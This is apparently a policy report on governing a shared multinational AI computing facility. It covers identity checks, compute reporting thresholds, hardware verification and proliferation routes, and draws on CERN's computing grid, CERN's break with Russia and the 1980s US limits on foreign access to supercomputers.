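# Controlling the use of frontier-scale computing shared by many countries

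## What a shared facility is and what the controls are meant to stop

A shared computing facility is a publicly funded computing centre, or a linked group of centres, that several states own or use under common rules. Scientists have used shared machines for decades. More recently, researchers have proposed a shared facility for artificial intelligence that is large enough to train the most capable models. It is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Its builders will have to prevent states or groups from gaining dangerous capabilities through it that its owners did not intend them to have. The proposals rely on identity checks on users, reports of large training runs, and verification through the hardware.

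No multinational public facility today trains frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. Everything known about the controls comes from precedents and partial cases, such as physics laboratories, shared supercomputers, export law and commercial cloud services.

### Compute, training and weights

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To set them, the developer feeds the model examples, and software adjusts the weights a little each time the model gets something wrong. This computation is called a training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says that the first and most computationally intensive stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer then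 refines the model for particular uses in cheaper stages. The finished weights are stored in a file, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

The chips are accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are the American company Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. "Compute" means the processing power they supply. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two to a stock and a flow, like the water in a bath and the water coming out of the tap. A machine that runs at one petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations a second) for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP.

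JUPITER, a shared European supercomputer at Jülich in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. *JUPITER* (2025), an announcement by its owner, EuroHPC JU, gives its speed as one exaFLOP/s (10¹⁸ operations a second) for scientific work and up to 80 exaFLOP/s for AI. The AI figure is higher because the numbers have fewer digits and the chips skip some of the zeros. Real training falls well short of that peak, but if a run on the whole machine sustained a fifth of it, 16 exaFLOP/s, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model trained with more than this amount of computation poses a systemic risk. One user could therefore train such a model on JUPITER if its owners gave that user the whole machine for about a week.

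Frontier models take much more computing to train. The largest training run on public record, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures. On the same assumption, JUPITER would need a year to do it. Colossus 2, a company site in Memphis, Tennessee, has the equivalent of about 1.11 million H100s (a standard Nvidia accelerator), according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (August 2026). That is about 46 times JUPITER's capacity, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in about eight days. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and every site that has held the record belongs to a company. The nearest public counterparts are the EU's planned "gigafactories", which would each have 100,000 chips or more, according to Stan (2026), *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*.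 Bidding for them is still under way.

### The parties to a shared machine

JUPITER is small by this measure, but its ownership is already complicated. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers, owns the machine and paid for half of it. A German federal ministry and a North Rhine-Westphalia state ministry split the other half. EuroHPC and a German partner, the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, jointly allocate the computing time, and researchers and companies across Europe can apply for it. A frontier facility would involve the same kinds of parties, and each would have more at stake.

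The operator is the organisation that runs the machine day to day. Its staff schedule the jobs, hold the logs and know more than anyone else about what the chips are doing. They want a busy machine and users who trust them with confidential work, so they have reasons to keep controls light.

The host state is the country where the machines are located. Its courts and police have jurisdiction over the building, its grid supplies the power, and its government could take over the facility in a crisis. The contributing states have paid for a share of machines that are not in their possession. They want their allotted computing time and want their researchers' work kept from the other states using the facility. They also need some assurance that the host isn't secretly using more than it declares.

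Another party is the supplier state, whose export law governs the chips. At present this is mainly the United States. It can have a strong say in the facility without owning any part of it, because it can attach conditions to a sale or refuse to license the next generation of accelerators. It mainly wants to prevent its rivals from getting from the shared machine what its export controls deny them.

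The users are the laboratories, firms and public bodies that run the jobs. They want quick access and secrecy for their code and data. One government may have several of these roles at once. Germany is both host and contributor at Jülich, and it funds institutions that employ some of the users there.

### Three controls

To find out who is using the machine, a provider can run a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice borrowed from banking. The provider has to establish who the customer is, who is behind it and what it wants the service for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require large cloud companies to do this before they grant access above a set amount of compute. They would also have to link every later log entry to a verified identity, so that they can trace use and cut it off. The check is more reliable for identity than for purpose, because the provider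 mostly has to take the customer's word for what the service will be used for.

Reporting thresholds are meant to show how much compute customers are using. A developer or operator must declare to an authority any training run or cluster of chips above a set amount of compute. Usage accumulates over time, so nobody can be certain on the first day which customer will exceed the threshold. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest warnings at, for instance, 50% and 80% of the threshold. They add that a customer on course to reach it needs thousands of scarce chips and has to request them well ahead, which gives the provider some notice. The declared figure is a rough guide to how capable a model may be, and its accuracy depends on the person declaring it. Ansari found that the arrangements in the EU, the United States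 and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

Hardware-level verification tests whether an operator's declarations are true by using the chips themselves, and the equipment around them, to check where the chips are or what they compute. A chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement that proves its identity and the software it is running. An inspector can also put a meter on the power feed and compare the electricity a cluster draws with the work its operator has declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) defines verification as the ability of an outside party to check what an operator is doing, and says the method must work even against an operator who is trying to hide computation. That is a much stricter standard than a cloud company's billing system has to meet. Ansari rates twenty hardware mechanisms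 for readiness and concludes that those a treaty would need most are the least mature.

### Three routes of proliferation

Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or groups. Capable models are dangerous because they are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both civil and harmful work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It also notes that criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in their operations. A shared machine could spread such capabilities in three ways.

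One threat is chip diversion, in which somebody resells accelerators bought for the facility or sends them to a country that could not have bought them. Governments are best placed to block this route because hardware can be tracked. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes it as a physical good that one can identify, count and track. Diversion is also a slow way to build a rival cluster, since a frontier run takes at least tens of thousands of chips and the facility's operators would notice losing that many. Hardware-level verification is the right control for this threat, because an inventory backed by attestation or location checks can establish that the delivered chips are still in the hall. Export law cannot do this alone. According to Ansari, it assumes that someone can detect diversion after the sale but provides no means of doing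 so. KYC checks and run reports help little, since someone who steals a chip needs no account on the machine.

A facility can also be misused without removing any chips. A user with a valid login might spend computing time on a forbidden purpose, such as a model for designing weapons, or pass the login to someone the facility would have turned away. A KYC check may keep the wrong user out, a report brings a large run to the authority's attention, and verification can expose a run that nobody declared. These controls are weakest at identifying a run's purpose. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider can learn without reading its customers' files. Using information it mostly already has, a provider can probably tell what type of computation a job is (such as training a model or running a finished one) and how much compute it has used. It cannot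 tell what data went into the training without access to the customer's code and data. From outside, training a protein model for vaccine research could look much like training one for a harmful purpose.

The size of a job is also an unreliable warning. Training an existing model a little further on dangerous material takes far less compute than the original training did, and may stay well below any threshold set for frontier runs. A user who splits a large job between several facilities may also stay below the threshold if nobody adds up the compute used at each one.

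The last route is for a participant to leave with trained weights and know-how, and the three controls do little to stop this. Even if the facility has vetted the user, the user has declared the run, and inspectors have confirmed the figure from the hardware, the run still produces a file that the user can take away. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Very often the user is entitled to the file, because the purpose of the computing time was to produce it. The model can then run on other machines in other countries without supervision. If the holder publishes the weights, no one can recall them, and the safeguards built into the model become easier to remove.

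Some capability and know-how would leak from a facility even if every weight file stayed inside it. A developer with access to a model's outputs can copy part of its capability through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who improved models markedly with as few as 1,000 such examples. Engineers also leave the facility knowing which methods worked.

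The controls have some indirect value on this route. KYC checks narrow the circle of people who could take the weights, and the authorities learn from reports which weights exist and who made them. But stopping a copy from leaving requires separate security and property measures, such as locked-down storage, limits on what users may download, and an agreement about who owns the result. Heim and colleagues also make this distinction. They give compute providers four roles, as securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer, and assign the protection of weights to the securer.

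### Why sharing changes the problem

Most of the thinking about these controls has focused on commercial providers. In principle, a company can close the account of any customer who fails the check or breaks the rules, and lose some revenue, because nobody has a right to rent its chips. But a state that helped pay for a shared machine has a claim to its share, so an operator who turns down that state's laboratory is refusing one of the machine's owners. The owners could agree on grounds for refusal in advance, but they would then have to define forbidden purposes in terms that every member accepts for its own scientists, including those who work on defence.

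The commercial scheme also relies on a provider that is separate from both the developer and the regulator. At a shared facility, the same governments may own the machine, write its rules and employ its users. The operator's reports are then less trustworthy, at least on matters where the host or a large contributor has something to hide, so the other members will want evidence that doesn't come through the operator. But unlike a national laboratory, a jointly owned facility can have staff from several governments in the control room, and a secret project has to escape the notice of all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the visiting staff can see and understand the logs.

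Preventing proliferation is in tension with the purpose of public computing. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "compute divide", in which a few organisations hold frontier-scale capacity while academics, smaller firms and most of the world have orders of magnitude less, and it presents public compute as the remedy. On that view, participants are paying for the spread of skills and models to them, but if a model is capable enough, that spread is also the third route of proliferation. Physicists who share a particle accelerator face a much milder version of this problem. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls this a serious disanalogy with CERN, because frontier AI is much more dual-use and arguably a vital strategic asset. He therefore drops the CERN label and proposes a partnership of allies led by the United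 States. The hardest refusals would then come at admission, before a state has paid for anything, though the allies would still have to decide what each of them may take home.

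## CERN and its computing grid, 1954 to 2026

CERN is a particle physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France. Its member states share the cost of the accelerators, and physicists from many other countries also use them. CERN's founding treaty came into force on 29 September 1954, so the member states have had about seventy years to settle who may use a shared machine and for what. Since 2022 they have also had to decide what to do when a participating state goes to war.

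### Controlling purpose by treaty

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN's founding treaty, has one sentence on military work. CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available.

The treaty does not define "military requirements", and does not need to, because the same article limits CERN to a list of activities: accelerators for high-energy physics, work on cosmic rays, theory, training, and contacts between scientists and institutes. Each member state has one vote on the Council, CERN's governing body. Two-thirds of all member states must approve any major new programme or any change to a programme's definition. Adding weapons research to the list would require an amendment, which every member state would have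 to accept in writing. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

Within those limits, CERN approves experiments one at a time. A group of institutions writes a proposal, a specialist committee reviews it, and CERN's Research Board decides. General conditions then bind every institution that takes part. The current version, from December 2020, is an annex to CERN's *DRDn Collaboration Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), a draft template for agreements on detector research. The conditions allow only experiments for peaceful purposes. Each collaboration must publish its results and, where applicable, its data, and must notify CERN of forthcoming papers. In the earlier conditions, CERN (2008) asked institutions only to "strive to publish".

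None of this requires anyone to classify research, because publication largely takes the place of inspection. A group that used its accelerator time for a hidden purpose would have to explain the missing results to partners in other countries who were counting on them. This check is crude, however, and would miss any military purpose that needs only honest measurements, since a weapons laboratory can read the journals too.

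The treaty also requires more openness from CERN than from its member states. They have to help scientific information circulate, but each can withhold anything it thinks would harm its security if disclosed. A government can therefore read everything CERN produces while keeping its own related work secret on security grounds.

Other institutions have made similar promises. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) cites the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organisation in Dubna, near Moscow, which declares that its results may serve only peaceful purposes. The collection also describes Germany's "civil clauses", which are commitments to do only civil work.

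### From home institute to computing account

To become a CERN user, a physicist needs a legal link with a home institution, usually an employer or a university, and that institution must belong to an experiment. Institutions join by signing the experiment's memorandum of understanding. Most of CERN's template memorandum is not legally binding, but its general conditions are, and they make each institution responsible for its own people's compliance. CERN (2026) also expects the home institution to follow up any request for information about its team members.

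The next step is registration, which CERN's *EDH Pre-Registration form* describes (EDH is the laboratory's electronic document system). The institution's team leader, or someone the leader has authorised, opens a file for the newcomer, who adds personal details, a copy of the passport and a declaration from the home institution. The team leader checks the details against the passport and signs. Staff in CERN's Users Office then match the person against existing records and also sign. Finally, the newcomer signs an initial contract of at most three years, in person at the Users Office.

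That route is for people who will work on the site. Somebody who only needs the computers can register as an "external participant". The form asks for an identity document, but no declaration from the home institution and no visit are required. CERN gives external participants a computing account and remote access to the experiment's data, but no contract or right to enter the site. CERN therefore applies stricter checks for access to its buildings than for access to its computers, which is sensible at a laboratory with radiation areas and heavy equipment. An AI facility would need to do the reverse, because a user abroad with a login can do nearly everything that matters there.

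External participants ask the service desk to activate their account, and then have five days to pass an online security course. According to CERN's *Account Management Flyer for End Users*, an older document, they must also accept the computing rules within those five days or CERN blocks the account. The rules date from October 2000, and CERN's *Operational Circular No. 5 (Rev.1)*, in force since January 2023, changed only their wording. According to CERN's *IT Tools*, users must protect their accounts, keep their passwords to themselves, act at once to contain security incidents and help investigate network problems. Limited personal use is acceptable. The managers of each computing service can withdraw access from anyone who breaks that service's rules.

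As a know-your-customer check, this procedure works well for establishing a person's identity and which institution backs them. It doesn't cover purpose, because the Research Board settled that when it approved the experiment. The form also has no step for screening names against sanctions lists. CERN decides how much central computing each collaboration receives, which partly serves as a reporting threshold because large users have to ask first.

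The procedure is weaker when people leave. If a team member has already left, the team leader has to ask the Users Office in writing to close the contract. CERN may not know that a user has changed jobs until the old employer reports it.

### Export controls at an open laboratory

CERN's openness applies to its results but not to its equipment. Its template memorandum makes each institution responsible for obeying the export controls and sanctions that apply to it and its researchers. This clause is one of the few in the memorandum with legal force. It also covers industrial partners, whose contracts must restrict the results of the cooperation to non-military, peaceful use. CERN therefore leaves much of the judgement to institutions that are subject to different national laws.

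CERN has a detailed procedure for goods that leave its site. *Meyrin_exp_US*, an instruction page from October 2024, covers electronics shipped through the Swiss side of the site. Particle detectors and some weapons both need chips that survive radiation. A physicist who ships such a chip has to give its export-control code and declare that nobody will use it for missiles.

The export licence CERN needs depends on the destination. CERN holds a general Swiss licence that covers any dual-use goods for 29 named countries, including the United States, Japan, Turkey and Ukraine. A second licence allows temporary shipments of the radiation-tolerant chips to other countries, except Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Georgia, Armenia, Moldova and those under Swiss sanctions. The Swiss authorities may demand proof that the goods came back. SECO, the Swiss economics ministry's export-control authority, issued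 this second licence, *Licence générale extraordinaire d'exportation LGE No. 8042828* (2023), for only two years. For any other export, CERN needs a specific licence and a certificate from the end user.

International organisations usually have some legal immunity, but CERN still applies for export licences like any other exporter. American law also constrains its exports. If a component needs a licence from the US Department of Commerce, CERN's instructions allow only a temporary shipment. A frontier computing facility full of American accelerator chips would face the same difficulty on a far larger scale.

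### A grid of 170 centres

The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest accelerator, produces more data than any one computing centre could handle. CERN and its partners therefore built the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which joins more than 170 computing centres in over 40 countries into one system. According to CERN, more than 12,000 physicists use the grid, which runs over 2 million tasks a day on about 1.4 million processor cores. CERN says it supplies only about 20% of the grid's resources itself.

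The centres divide the work into tiers. Bird (2017) describes CERN and a centre in Hungary as the top tier at that time, where staff recorded the data, did the first processing and sent out copies. Below them, large centres keep permanent copies and reprocess the data, and smaller ones run simulations and individual physicists' analyses. Sixty-three memoranda of understanding covered 167 sites in 2017.

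A physicist can submit a program without knowing where the data are, and the grid assigns it to a centre to run. This is computational access, the ability to create, load or execute a program on a machine rather than only read its results. Centres routinely run code written by people in other countries whom their staff have never met.

The grid divides the vetting of users among certificate authorities, experiments and computing centres. For nearly twenty years it has relied mainly on digital certificates. A certificate authority, often a national one, establishes who the physicist is and issues a file that ties the person's name to a cryptographic key. The experiment then adds a signed statement that the person is a member and has a certain role. The computing centre doesn't have to check the physicist's passport again. It checks both signatures against its list of trusted issuers and decides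 what the physicist's program may do.

The common standards come from the Interoperable Global Trust Federation (IGTF), in which identity providers and the computing infrastructures that rely on them agree on shared policies. IGTF (2024) defines levels of assurance, so that a centre knows how much checking lies behind a credential. Under a lighter profile, an issuer has to guarantee only that each identity is unique and will never be reassigned to anyone else. Such a credential may not be enough to trace the individual, so IGTF advises combining it with other checks. On the grid, an experiment's registration of its members can provide such a check.

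An authority can revoke a certificate by adding its serial number to a public list, which the centres download at intervals. A centre that hasn't downloaded the new list will still accept the certificate. The experiment can also remove a user from its membership register, and any centre can ban the user from its own machines. Each centre controls only its own hardware, so when one finds a stolen credential, the others stay exposed until they hear of it and act.

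The grid is now moving from certificates to tokens, which typically expire quickly and so are less useful to a thief than credentials that last for months. CERN had retired the old membership service by July 2024, and GÉANT's *Token based authorisation* (2025) reported that ATLAS, one of the collider's main experiments, used tokens for about a quarter of its file transfers. A token states what its bearer may do but need not show a computing centre who the bearer is. That suits physicists, but some proposals for cloud providers call for every log entry to be traceable to a verified person. To meet that standard, a frontier facility using tokens would have to keep a reliable record of who received each one.

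### Ending cooperation with Russia and Belarus

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 8 March CERN suspended Russia's observer status, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). In June the Council decided to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus when the current agreements expired. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reported that people from Russian and Belarusian institutions could not get new passes, but that scientists, engineers and IT specialists from Russia who already had passes could keep working until 30 November 2024. In spring 2023 the experimental collaborations decided to leave the names of Russian institutes off their papers.

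In December 2023, the CERN Council confirmed that it would end its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. CERN (2023) announced that the agreement with Belarus would end on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024. The Council's resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, also terminated the memoranda through which Russian institutes took part in individual experiments.

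The measures applied to institutions, so Russians and Belarusians with a post at an institute elsewhere could stay. About 15 Belarusian scientists lost their access in June 2024, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*, and a CERN spokesman said that September that fewer than 500 scientists were still at Russian institutes. By the end of November fewer than 350 remained, most of whom didn't live in Geneva, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). Some of the fall may be due to scientists finding jobs in other countries.

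CERN treated the Dubna institute differently from Russia's national institutes. Meduza reported that in 2022 the institute lost its observer status at CERN, and CERN gave up its own observer status at the institute. Scientists from each could no longer sit on the other's scientific councils and committees, and the two organisations cancelled their joint conferences. Their cooperation agreement was due to expire in January 2025, and CERN announced in June 2022 that the Council would review it well before then. The agreement survived, so physicists employed at Dubna kept a formal link to CERN that their colleagues at Russia's national institutes lost. In December 2024, Physics Today described the institute as the only exception, and a controversial one.

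If the Dubna agreement renewed for the usual five years, it covers all of 2026 and runs until January 2030. The Russian and Belarusian agreements have ended, so those countries' institutes remain outside in 2026 unless the Council concludes new agreements. The draft template of October 2024 allows CERN to end an institution's participation whenever the Council restricts cooperation with a particular state.

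CERN stopped admitting new people from the two countries' institutes within months of the invasion, but the last Russian institutes left two years and nine months after it. For a shared AI facility, this delay is the most worrying part of the history, because a state whose existing users kept access for that long could finish several frontier training runs.

Russia was also easier to exclude than a part-owner would be, because as an observer it had no vote in the Council and no ownership share in the laboratory. The exclusion deprived Russian physicists of little knowledge, since they kept what they had learned and can still read the new results that CERN publishes.

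### Borrowing the vetting without the publication rule

CERN's treaty requires it to publish its results, which it can tolerate because they are hard to turn into weapons. This is partly because its founders confined the laboratory to high-energy physics. The few dangerous items, such as radiation-tolerant chips, are physical objects that an export office can stop. At a frontier AI facility, the main product is a file of weights, which may itself be dangerous. A facility that copied CERN's treaty word for word would have to publish the weights, giving the capability to everyone, including the states and groups that its identity checks were meant to exclude.

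Supporters of the model can answer that the vetting doesn't depend on the publication rule. A computing centre on the grid accepts a certificate because it trusts the issuer, whether or not the results are later published. An AI facility could let national bodies vet their own researchers to a common standard, have a project board confirm what each person is working on, and keep the model weights secure. Members would not have to give the host state their researchers' full files, and some may accept no other arrangement.

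This answer is right about identity, because a shared facility will have users from many countries and no single office can judge all their passports and employers. It is less convincing about purpose, because the duty to publish helps keep users honest at CERN. A facility without that duty needs another way to learn what a run was for, such as letting inspectors from several member countries examine the code and data in confidence.

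On the grid, a national body that vouches for the wrong person exposes other countries to some wasted computing time and perhaps a security incident. At a frontier facility, the user could copy the model itself, and the state that vouches for the user may also be the one that wants it. Common standards are a good defence against forged identities, but they don't help against a government that gives secret instructions to a real scientist whose passport, employer and certificate are all genuine. If the scientist copied the model, revoking the credential afterwards wouldn't recover it.

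Job size also affects how use can be vetted. If all 1.4 million cores on the grid were busy all day, 2 million tasks would average about 17 hours each on a single core. Nobody could review that many small jobs individually, so the grid has to rely on credentials. A frontier training run occupies much of a machine for weeks, and a facility might host only a few in a year. Its owners could examine each one by hand, including the people involved, the code and the plans for the weights. Federated vetting would be more useful for the many smaller users who adapt or test existing models, though some of the most dangerous work is also small enough to go unnoticed among their jobs.

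## Foreign scientists on Western supercomputers, 1984 to 1989

CERN mainly checks which institution vouches for a physicist, whereas in the 1980s the United States wanted to control access to supercomputers, the fastest computers of the time, by nationality. US export law already kept the machines out of communist countries. Officials concluded that the law would achieve little if a Soviet scientist could run the same program while visiting a country that owned a supercomputer.

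### The agreement with Japan

Only the United States and Japan made supercomputers. On 16 March 1984 a committee of US agencies decided to seek an agreement with the Japanese government, which accepted. Foreign buyers of either country's supercomputers then had to deny access to nationals of countries blacklisted by COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their export controls. The blacklist included the Soviet bloc and China. These details come from the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a formerly secret file containing an options paper of 6 August 1985 and the minutes of a meeting six days later. West Germany also took part in the arrangement. William Schneider, the under secretary of state who chaired the US committee, told the other agencies to treat the arrangement's existence as classified.

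Japan also applied the rule at home. Schneider told the August meeting that the Japanese government had already refused three dozen visa applications on these grounds. The United States had no such rule for machines on its own territory, and its negotiators could only say that the matter was under review. Schneider thought the foreign agreements would not last unless Washington adopted an equivalent rule.

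The arrangement with Japan lasted into the 1990s. In June 1991 the White House (1991) announced updated procedures, under which each government would consult the other before selling a supercomputer to a country that posed a security or proliferation concern. The procedures also required strict safeguards for such sales, an early form of the standard conditions the United States attached to exports in that decade.

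### Hundreds of hours

In August 1985 there were 109 US-made supercomputers in the world, not counting those at the Defense Department. Sixty-five were in the United States, with 29 at government installations, 30 in the private sector and six at universities. Anyone could lease time on two of the private machines. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, was about to pay for four new supercomputer centres, at Princeton, Cornell, the University of Illinois and the University of California, San Diego.

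No policy had ever kept scientists from the blacklisted countries off American supercomputers, and they had already used them for "hundreds of hours", according to the options paper. Some officials contended that this was more than enough time for significant military or intelligence work, such as nuclear weapons design and anti-submarine warfare. *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985), a newspaper report on the plan, says a supercomputer could solve in a day problems that took the largest conventional computers months or years.

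But the paper gives no example of anyone doing such work. At the August meeting, almost every agency wanted a strict ban for the government's own machines, but the Energy Department and the White House science office hesitated. Their representatives said that nobody had briefed them on the threat and that the facts for restricting access "were not well developed". Somebody pointed out that the Energy Department had helped to negotiate the agreement with Japan. The two agencies asked the others to wait until they had visited the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and Schneider agreed.

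### No access, exceptions or monitoring

The paper offered three options for university and private machines, which were harder to deal with. The strictest was to bar access entirely, with the government refusing visas to scientists from the blacklisted countries or writing restrictions into their visas. This option gave the most protection and matched both Japan's practice and the terms foreign buyers had to accept. The government would enforce it instead of universities and companies, and officials expected it to affect few people.

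A ban might lead communist governments to retaliate against American scientists working in their countries. It would stop harmless research as well as dangerous research, and some academics would see it as an attack on their freedom. It also might not catch every agent, so the FBI and the immigration service would have to watch the few people likely to try to get around it. The paper expected most trouble at commercial time-sharing centres, which knew their customers less well than universities knew their users.

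A softer version kept the ban but let the government grant exceptions case by case. Academics would prefer this, but officials would have to review each case, and the centres would still have to do much of the paperwork and enforcement that monitoring would require. The exceptions would also make it harder to insist that other countries impose a complete ban.

The remaining option was monitored access, which the paper calls "indirect access". Someone would screen the programs of scientists from the blacklisted countries, who could then do basic research that posed no security threat. Joint projects could continue, and the centres would learn more about what these users were computing. Officials broadly agreed that such scientists were unlikely to risk military work on an American machine if they thought someone was monitoring it, which is a good argument for this option.

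The paper objected to monitoring mostly on practical grounds. Monitoring needed a complicated bureaucracy, left more room for misuse than a ban, and would be difficult to apply to users who connected from elsewhere. The managers of the centres would almost certainly have to decide who got access and enforce the decision, which the authors assumed would make them uncomfortable. The paper also made a diplomatic objection, that if the United States readily let these scientists use its machines at home, it could not go on making foreign buyers keep them out.

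Discomfort was probably a smaller problem for managers than the difficulty of screening programs, which required recognising a weapons calculation in another scientist's code. Sanger (1985), in *Curb on Campus Computers*, reported that, according to Pentagon officials, Soviet scientists had privately asked American colleagues for supercomputer time to model the atmosphere after a nuclear war. Donald Goldstein, a Pentagon trade official, saw an "obvious spillover" from that study to the effects of a nuclear explosion on an American target. A centre manager would have had to decide whether the study was climate science or weapons research, when it could have been both.

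Whichever option the committee chose, it also wanted the centres to adopt voluntary security measures: guarding the computer, its software and all terminals, giving every user a password, and dividing access into categories. NSF accepted everything except the physical security of remote terminals, which it said was impracticable because there were so many. It suggested better security on the front-end computers, the smaller machines that pass users' jobs to the supercomputer. This was sensible, since a centre could control its own front-end computers much more easily than offices across the country. The committee asked its working group to reconsider the terminals.

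Participants at the August meeting did not choose between the options. They decided to treat the NSF centres like private machines, so that universities would not have to run two systems of control. They also decided to send a team to several campuses to present a complete ban as the opening proposal and invite discussion.

### The universities refuse to police their users

NSF had already written a version of the ban into the contracts for its four new centres, with a clause that barred citizens of the Soviet bloc and China. Cornell, Princeton and Illinois refused the clause. San Diego accepted it, though the private company that would run the centre had negotiated that contract.

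NSF then proposed weaker wording that committed each centre only to follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. In September 1985, Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* reported that San Diego and the consortium running the Princeton centre accepted this, although the consortium kept the option of withdrawing. Illinois and Cornell still objected, and NSF dropped the requirement for them. The magazine's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers*, published in December, reported instead that every contract included a reminder about national policy.

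The universities objected partly on principle, because the centres would do no classified work and administrators did not want to police their own visitors. Stanford had already cancelled a Soviet robotics expert's visit in 1982 rather than enforce the State Department's restrictions on him. Academics also told Sanger that the danger was imaginary. They said no Soviet scientist would reveal an important military project by running it on an American computer, or get enough time there for truly extensive research. The claim about time is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of hours mentioned in the secret paper, which the academics had presumably not seen.

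Stephen Bryen, who directed the Pentagon's controls on technology exports, thought that giving people access to machines their countries could not buy would lose "the whole export-control battle in one swoop". He was right that a visitor can get the same answer from a program as an owner can. But access is a smaller transfer than a sale if staff actually monitor it, because a visitor, unlike an owner, gets limited hours on a machine whose staff can read the logs and close the account.

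In a five-page letter to Schneider on 27 September, NSF's director, Erich Bloch, listed what the foundation and the centres had agreed to do. Staff would keep the machines in locked rooms and watch them day and night. Only the contractors would hold the maintenance manuals, because these might help someone copy the hardware. The centres would record use by the millisecond and report it to NSF and to the scientist in charge of each project. Intelligence agencies could see the lists of users.

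Bloch thought unauthorised access would be difficult, and saw the misuse of a valid account as "the more significant concern". He expected peer review to deter such misuse. Most computing time would go to projects that other scientists had approved, and colleagues would soon notice a user who took more time than the results justified, especially one from the Soviet bloc. He also wanted to allow Soviet-bloc students small amounts of time under faculty supervision.

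His system resembles the monitored access in the options paper, except that it applied to everyone and nobody had to screen foreigners' programs. It would probably have caught a large theft of computing time. It was less able to catch a short military calculation inside a legitimate project, because it recorded how many milliseconds a program ran but not what the program was for. Heim and colleagues found much the same limit on what a cloud provider can learn today without reading its customers' files.

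NSF also tried to find out how many people a ban would affect. John Connolly, who ran its supercomputing office, had the State Department's computers check the names of 700 principal investigators, the scientists who lead research projects. The search found two Czech citizens. Connolly called it "a 1% problem" at most and thought the problem was too small to justify risking a valuable programme. His count left out the students and assistants who did much of the computing, so the real number was probably higher. He favoured case-by-case exceptions, for Chinese scholars for example, but Bryen had "serious doubts" that the government could administer them.

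Some of the ban's supporters distinguished between using a machine and receiving its results. In a letter printed in Physics Today's *Supercomputer access* (1986), Howard Greyber, a physicist at the Defense Department, wanted to bar Soviet-bloc scientists from hands-on use but would have let an American run an interesting Soviet calculation in basic research for them. He also suspected that Moscow was proposing a joint fusion project to get its scientists onto a Cray, a supercomputer from the leading US maker. The same suspicion would apply to any shared facility that gives its members access to the machine.

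### A ban that stalled

President Reagan signed a directive on research secrecy on 21 September 1985, six days before Bloch's letter. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, the directive called for the products of fundamental research to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and for the government to classify work where national security required control. This helped the universities, but the directive made an exception for existing law, including export law, and did not settle who could use a supercomputer. The American Physical Society was still protesting against the proposed ban in November.

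In May 1986, the Pentagon's head of research, Donald Hicks, publicly doubted the need for a ban without exceptions. Later that month, however, *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access Of Soviets to Computer Data* (Schrage, 1986) reported that the Pentagon had "recently ruled" that Soviet scientists should not use supercomputers in the United States. That was one department's position, whereas the universities' contracts referred to a national policy.

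Two years later the question was apparently still open. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Coalition Building Pays Off* reported in April 1988 that NSF had drafted guidelines allowing foreign scientists to use American supercomputers and had sent them to the administration. NSF would have had little need for new guidelines if a government-wide ban had been in force or its own preferred rules had already been adopted. Most likely, the ban stalled and the centres continued to rely on passwords, peer review and logs. NSF has since become stricter. The current policy of its shared computing programme, ACCESS (2025), bars users associated with state sponsors of terrorism or with organisations on several US restricted lists.

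The episode suggests that a supplier state can find it easier to impose conditions on foreign buyers than on its own institutions. The universities could refuse a contract, go to the newspapers and threaten to give up the machine. Foreign buyers were less able to object, because refusing the conditions usually meant having no supercomputer.

### The Cray in New Delhi

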